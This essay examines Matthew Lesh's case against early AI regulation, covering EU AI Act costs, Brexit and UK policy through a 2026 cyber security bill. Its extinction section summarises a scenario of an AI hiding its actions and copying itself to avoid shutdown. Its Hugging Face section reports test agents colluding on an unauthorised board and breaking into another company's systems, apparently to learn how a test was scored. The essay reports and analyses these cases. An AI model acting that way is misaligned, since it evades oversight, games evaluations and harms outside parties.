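The better evidence for Lesh comes from research on regulation in general. Willetts (2026), in *Promoting growth through regulatory reform*, cites an estimate that the accumulated cost of regulation cut American growth by 0.8 percentage points a year between 1997 and 2012. Willetts, a Conservative peer who chairs the government's Regulatory Innovation Office, also points out that delay favours established firms, which can afford to wait. The evidence on digital products is more direct. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that the EU's General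 Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had driven about a third of apps out of Google's app store, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of those apps may have endangered their users' privacy, but it is unlikely that all of them did.

There are only forecasts for the AI Act itself. The Commission estimated in 2021 that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The company would also need a quality-management system. Setting one up from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, according to the study behind the Commission's estimate. A multinational can spread that cost over dozens of products, and probably has such a system already. A start-up whose only product is a CV-screening tool could have to hire several fewer engineers.

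The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, extrapolated costs of this kind to the whole economy and predicted that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's study objected that most AI would fall outside the high-risk rules, and that many firms already did some of the required work. They seem to be right, which means the €31 billion figure is far too high, but a start-up with one high-risk product would still face the costs of complying.

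Nobody has been able to measure the AI Act's real cost because the EU keeps putting off the most expensive duties. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* reports that the Commission wanted to cut compliance burdens by 25% overall and by 35% for small firms. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

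The delay is partly a concession to critics like Lesh. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had warned in an official report in 2024 that the EU was "killing" its own companies with regulation. The rules were also delayed because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. The investment figures for 2025 and 2026 therefore predate the high-risk rules taking effect. Investors may have held back in anticipation, but a fair test of Lesh's prediction is still at least a year away.

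### Why Bard came late to the EU

Google opened Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, to British and American users on 21 March 2023. By May it offered Bard in 180 countries, but none in the EU, where Bard launched on 13 July. Supporters of the British approach often point to such delays. In *Me, myself and AI*, Sam Robinson of the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, counts earlier access to advanced AI among the possible gains from a separate British policy.

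Data protection rules held up Bard's launch in the EU. The AI Act can't have done so, because it was still a draft. In June 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google on behalf of the EU, said that the company planned to launch Bard that week but had not shown the commission an assessment of the risks to people's data. Google postponed the launch until it had answered the regulator's questions. It had reason to be careful, since Italy's regulator had forced ChatGPT offline for most of April.

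Londoners got Bard 16 weeks before Parisians, even though Britain had kept the GDPR almost word for word when it left the EU. The most likely explanation is that regulators applied the law differently. Meta's plan to train AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts was also delayed longer in the EU. The company paused it in both places in June 2024 after regulators raised concerns, then resumed in Britain that September and in the EU the following spring.

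These cases give Lesh some support, because they suggest that a relaxed regulator can bring products to Britain sooner. But they are poor evidence against the AI Act, and existing British regulators can be slow too. Willetts describes software that listens to a GP's consultation and writes it up. In June 2025 NHS England told hospitals and surgeries that such tools counted as medical devices even if they only summarised, which was "not quite" the view of the medicines regulator. This disagreement, which involved no AI statute, left the health service without a clear way to use a product that could save doctors hours of typing.

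### What Brexit allows

Other writers argue that leaving the EU gives Britain an advantage in AI, but Lesh's City AM article and October comment do not mention Brexit. Robinson sees "a potentially significant Brexit dividend" because one government can move faster than 27 member states. Willetts thinks Brexit has made Britain's growth problem worse overall but lets the country approve new technologies sooner. His example is a 2023 law on gene-edited crops that went further than the EU then allowed.

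Britain can decide what a company must do before selling an AI product to British customers. It can also change its data protection law, but if that law diverges too far from the GDPR, the European Commission can withdraw the decision that lets personal data flow freely from the EU to Britain. That would hurt many of the firms the change was meant to help.

Britain has no say over what its companies must do to sell in the EU. The Act applies to any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and to providers and users outside the EU if the system's output is used inside it. Suppose a company in Leeds makes the CV-screening tool. It can ignore the Act if it sells only to British employers, but if it sells to even one employer in Lyon, it must do everything a French competitor must do and also appoint a representative in the EU. It would then have to choose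 between running two versions of the tool and building every copy to the EU standard.

The benefit of lighter British rules therefore goes mainly to companies that sell at home or in other lightly regulated countries. A start-up can find its first customers in Britain and put off the cost of complying with the Act until it is larger. But the EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 69 million, so few ambitious companies will stay out of the EU market for good. Robinson warns that if British rules diverge too much, companies working in several countries will face higher costs and Britain will become less attractive to them. This danger is much smaller if Britain adds few rules, as Lesh preferred, than if it writes different rules of its own.

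Lesh shows the same preference on ordinary products. Before Brexit, a manufacturer could sell a toy or a phone charger in Britain with the CE mark, which declares that a product meets EU requirements. The government planned to replace it with a British mark. *Unilateral recognition of Europe's CE Mark would benefit British businesses and consumers* (Walmesley-Browne, 2022) describes a February 2022 report from the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA) that urged ministers to keep recognising EU product rules. When the government extended recognition by two years that November, Lesh said this merely delayed a "cliff edge" of lost access and higher costs. In the IEA's *The government should make recognition of the EU's CE mark permanent*, he asked for permanent recognition and for Britain to accept products from the United States, Japan and other countries with equivalent standards. The government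 later made recognition indefinite for 18 categories of product, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

Lesh wanted British buyers to be able to choose goods that met EU rules without the government forcing those rules on everyone else, so he has not favoured divergence from the EU for its own sake. His position is consistent with opposing an EU-style AI regime. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to carry the CE mark, so if Britain ever introduced its own checks for recruitment software, the same principle would let a tool that had passed the EU's checks be sold in Britain without further ones. This would not help the company in Leeds, because recognition by Britain alone would not change the EU's requirements for British products.

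## Is it safe to wait for specific problems before regulating the most powerful models?

People can miss out on jobs before anyone notices that a CV-screening tool is biased, but a tribunal can then compensate them and the vendor can correct the tool. Waiting for problems is riskier with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, because some of the people who build them think these models could cause irreversible harm. In 2023 Lesh did not find the worst of these predicted harms credible.

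### How likely is extinction?

The statement that Lesh answered in City AM was a single sentence that did not explain how AI might wipe out humanity. In reply, Lesh wrote of a "lack of plausible scenarios" in which a computer system could do it, but did not discuss any. He compared AI with the printing press, the Industrial Revolution and the internet, which were all disruptive and useful to bad actors but still worth having. In his October 2023 comment for the Institute of Economic Affairs, he drew the same lesson from Prometheus, who gave humanity fire in Greek myth, and warned that "fear mongering" could seriously damage a young industry.

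These comparisons leave out the main worry, which is that people could lose control of an AI system. Unlike a printing press, an AI agent can carry out a long series of steps without a person approving each one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described how this could go wrong in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his scenario, developers train a system to pursue a goal that differs slightly from what they want, and it becomes better than people at planning, programming and persuasion. It cannot reach its goal if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to hide what it is doing, copy itself to other computers and gather resources. By the time its developers notice, they can no longer stop it. Sceptics doubt most of these steps. They ask why smaller failures would not have alerted the developers first, and how a program could keep power stations and chip factories running without human help.

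Forecasters disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. Both estimates are consistent with Lesh's view that extinction is unlikely. But with about eight billion people alive, even a 0.38% chance means about 30 million expected deaths, so a low probability does not settle what governments should do. Lesh would also need to show that precautions would fail or that their drawbacks would outweigh their benefits.

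His warning about fear is an argument of that kind, and other industries offer some support for it. The economist Stephen Jarvis and two colleagues estimated that Germany's closure of nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution, because coal replaced much of the lost power. In AI, by contrast, three years of warnings about extinction, many from the heads of AI companies, have not scared investors away so far.

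### Permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle

Less than four weeks before his article appeared, Lesh interviewed Thierer, whose book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) is one of the best-known defences of letting people innovate first. Thierer argued that the law should allow experiments with new technology by default. Anyone who wants to stop an invention must make a compelling case that it will do serious harm, and society can deal with other problems if they appear. He contrasted this with the precautionary principle, which he described as the belief that innovators must prove a product harmless before they may use it. He argued that policy based on worst-case scenarios prevents the best outcomes. Voters rarely notice losses of this kind, such as a medicine that was never invented.

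Thierer was describing the strictest form of the precautionary principle. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed to a milder form: where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty did not justify delaying cost-effective measures against it. The strict form would have kept ChatGPT off the market, because OpenAI could not have proved it harmless. Under the Rio form, a government could require developers to report accidents without first proving that AI might kill everyone, because reporting costs little.

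Thierer allows exceptions too, for harms that are highly probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. An AI takeover would be irreversible and catastrophic, but nobody can show it is highly probable, and by the time it was immediate it might be too late to legislate. His test works better for dangers people have faced before, such as explosives, than for one that may give little warning.

Those are Thierer's views. Lesh's complaint about "precautionary overregulation" is broadly similar, but he doesn't mention permissionless innovation in his City AM article or his October comment, and in October he accepted that some safety measures would be necessary.

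### The six-month pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American charity, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that other work could go on and that governments should impose a moratorium if developers refused. Lesh wrongly described the letter as a call to pause all AI development.

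Lesh thought governments were "largely powerless to resist the march of AI". He argued that if they tried, Western developers would build open-source systems underground, and China and Russia would get a "free kick".

Lesh was too pessimistic about enforcement, at least for the largest models. Sam Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. A rival would have needed thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. The United States had also been restricting exports of these chips to China since October 2022. Hobbyists could adapt a small model in secret, but few developers would build a hidden data centre to avoid a six-month delay.

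The argument about China is much better. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched the best American models from a few months earlier, despite the export controls. A pause in the West alone would have narrowed that gap. The letter's signatories wanted a pause that included every important developer and that outsiders could verify, but they did not explain how to persuade Beijing to join. Russia was a weaker example because it has no developer near the frontier. A pause in Britain alone would have achieved very little because, as Smith points out, the country has no general-purpose AI developer of its own. Google DeepMind, which Lesh cited as a British strength, belongs to an American company.

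The objections to a pause don't count against a duty to test models or report accidents. A pause helps rivals because work stops, but a developer can build its next model while the current one is being tested, and reporting an accident takes up only a few people's time. The duty is also easier to enforce than a pause, since Britain can make it a condition of doing business there. China itself has required security assessments for many public chatbots since August 2023, although mainly to control what they say about politics. The more realistic danger is that American companies would release models late in Britain, or not at all, which would hurt British users without giving Chinese developers any extra time.

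### Acting too late and acting too early

The main objection to waiting is that some harms may spread too fast, or grow too large, to correct afterwards. In its October 2026 press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, the Cabinet Office warned that a major incident involving AI agents "could play out quicker and wider" than the incidents governments are designed to handle. A car with faulty brakes endangers the people near it, and the manufacturer can recall the model before most of the cars cause an accident. But a developer may run thousands of copies of an AI agent at once, all with the same fault and all working faster than a person can follow.

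Courts are a poor remedy for harm on that scale, and in the worst case nobody would be left to sue. A company can pay no more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost ten times as much.

Lesh's side can reply that rules written early may target the wrong danger. The open letter set its limit at GPT-4, and models that match GPT-4 on many tests now run on a good laptop, so a law fixed at that level would now cover hobbyists. The EU's threshold for the most capable models is based only on the computing power used in training, but since late 2024 developers have also improved their models by letting them reason for longer before they answer. The European Commission can adjust the figure and designate other models itself, so EU officials expected the threshold to need correcting.

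This reply is a strong objection to rules that tell developers how to build a model or that assume one particular route to disaster, but a weak one to rules for collecting information. A government that learns of accidents quickly is better placed to respond whichever danger turns out to be real, and it needs that information to deal with problems "as they arise", as Lesh wanted.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

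In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

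The Cabinet Office describes loss of control as a risk "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight", and the break-in fits that description. Agents went beyond the limits their developer had set, co-operated on a large scale without permission, and attacked another company's computers. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, mentions reports of similar cases that year, in which agents from American developers carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

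The incident is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. The agents wanted information about a test, and METR's findings do not suggest that they meant to hurt anyone or could have survived a determined effort to shut them down. One part of Bostrom's scenario, in which a system breaks its limits to pursue a goal its makers did not intend, has now happened on a small scale, but nobody has seen a system take lasting control of the physical resources it would need to operate without people. Lesh's remark about plausible scenarios seems harder to defend than it did in 2023, but the break-in does not refute it.

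The incident gives some support to both sides of the debate over when to regulate. Hundreds of agents joined an attack that their developer had not authorised, with the sort of speed and scale that worries the Cabinet Office. But the break-in happened during a safety test, so a law requiring testing before release would not have prevented it unless the law also said how securely developers must run their tests.

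California has since used existing law in the way Lesh preferred. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November, the Los Angeles Times reported, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit came four months after the attack, a delay that is tolerable when the damage is limited and the defendant is one of the richest start-ups in the world.

### From voluntary testing to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

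British ministers began with a policy close to Lesh's. In a speech in October 2023, Sunak said that people did not need to lose sleep over the extreme risks, and asked how governments could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He also said that AI companies should not be left to assess their own models, and announced an AI Safety Institute to test them. In his response, Lesh praised Sunak's caution about regulation but did not mention the institute.

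At a summit at Bletchley Park the following week, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. The agreement was voluntary, and Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had yet to give the institute early access. Later that year, the institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before they came out. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and told it to concentrate on crime and national security.

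Labour's manifesto of June 2024 promised "binding regulation" of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the bill promised in the King's Speech would turn the voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the AI Safety Institute independent of ministers. The bill later stalled. Rishi Sunak said in 2025 that not regulating was the right thing to do. He became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic that year, which gave him a financial interest in the question, though he had said much the same as prime minister.

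In February 2026 the government was still giving the white paper's answer. When a peer asked how well cyber security law dealt with threats from AI, the minister, Baroness Lloyd, began by listing rules that already applied, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The reports about agents then increased the pressure on ministers. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that by September peers were asking for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems.

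Narayan at first resisted a frontier AI law. He said, partly because of his argument about copyright, that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS whom Breese quotes, thought this overstated the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed work in Britain risks a lawsuit, which is not a ban. The argument also does not apply to models that companies train in California and sell to British customers.

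Within weeks Narayan was asking for more. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks. He said the AI Security Institute now had more than 100 technical specialists and was testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he also said that the government had spent the past few weeks working with developers and the American government "to retain access" to models before their release. After three years, the institute still depended on others' consent for that access. It also cannot block a release. Narayan told developers that day that they should not release a system whose risks they could not control, but he had no general power to make them comply.

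### The October clause

The government chose to act through a bill already in Parliament that had little to do with AI. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates 2018 regulations that protect essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water from cyberattacks. MPs passed it on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). The government tabled its AI clause in the House of Lords on 19 October.

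The clause can apply to AI developers through their customers. Smith explains that if an energy company relies on an AI model, both the model and its developer could come under the Bill as a critical supplier. Ministers could then use their inspection and testing powers, and impose sanctions if the developer refused. The clause probably wouldn't affect the vendor of a CV-screening tool unless an essential service came to depend on the tool.

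Smith considers this discretion very broad and objects that ministers introduced it at the last stage for substantial amendments, with a single day's debate likely on 26 October. The government has described a more modest purpose, which Telecompaper summarises as helping officials understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. Both accounts can be right, because a minister may ask for wide powers and intend to use them narrowly, but a later minister could use them differently.

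The clause is unlikely to impose detailed duties on developers before 2027, because consultation and secondary legislation are still to come. It is also not the law that Labour promised in 2024. Reynolds's refusal in December to make independent testing compulsory before release suggests that ministers want a power they can use case by case, without a standing duty on every developer. Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute is "treading a delicate path" between its access to the companies and louder calls to regulate them.

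Lesh has not commented publicly on the clause, but much of it fits what he said in 2023. Agents that break into computers are a specific problem that has arisen. The government is amending a scheme that existing regulators enforce, rather than creating a super-AI-regulator or making anyone wait for a licence.

Near-miss reporting, which Narayan said on 12 October that he was considering for the same regime, fits best. In aviation, pilots already report when two aircraft come too close, and investigators look for the cause without waiting for a collision. A government that did the same for AI would still be responding to events, but ones in which nobody had yet been hurt. This would cost little compared with the EU's documentation for high-risk systems, provided that officials defined a near miss narrowly enough to avoid a flood of trivial reports.

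Compulsory testing is harder to reconcile with his views. The Microsoft plan he rejected included testing and risk assessment, although he objected mainly to the delay and to the advantage for big firms. As Smith describes it, the clause does not make a release wait for approval, and it is most likely to affect large developers. Ordering tests after an incident like the one at Hugging Face would be roughly what he recommended to Sunak. But if ministers ordered them for every new model that a hospital or power company might one day use, he could fairly call that precautionary regulation, and he would have to argue that the precaution does more harm than the accidents it prevents.
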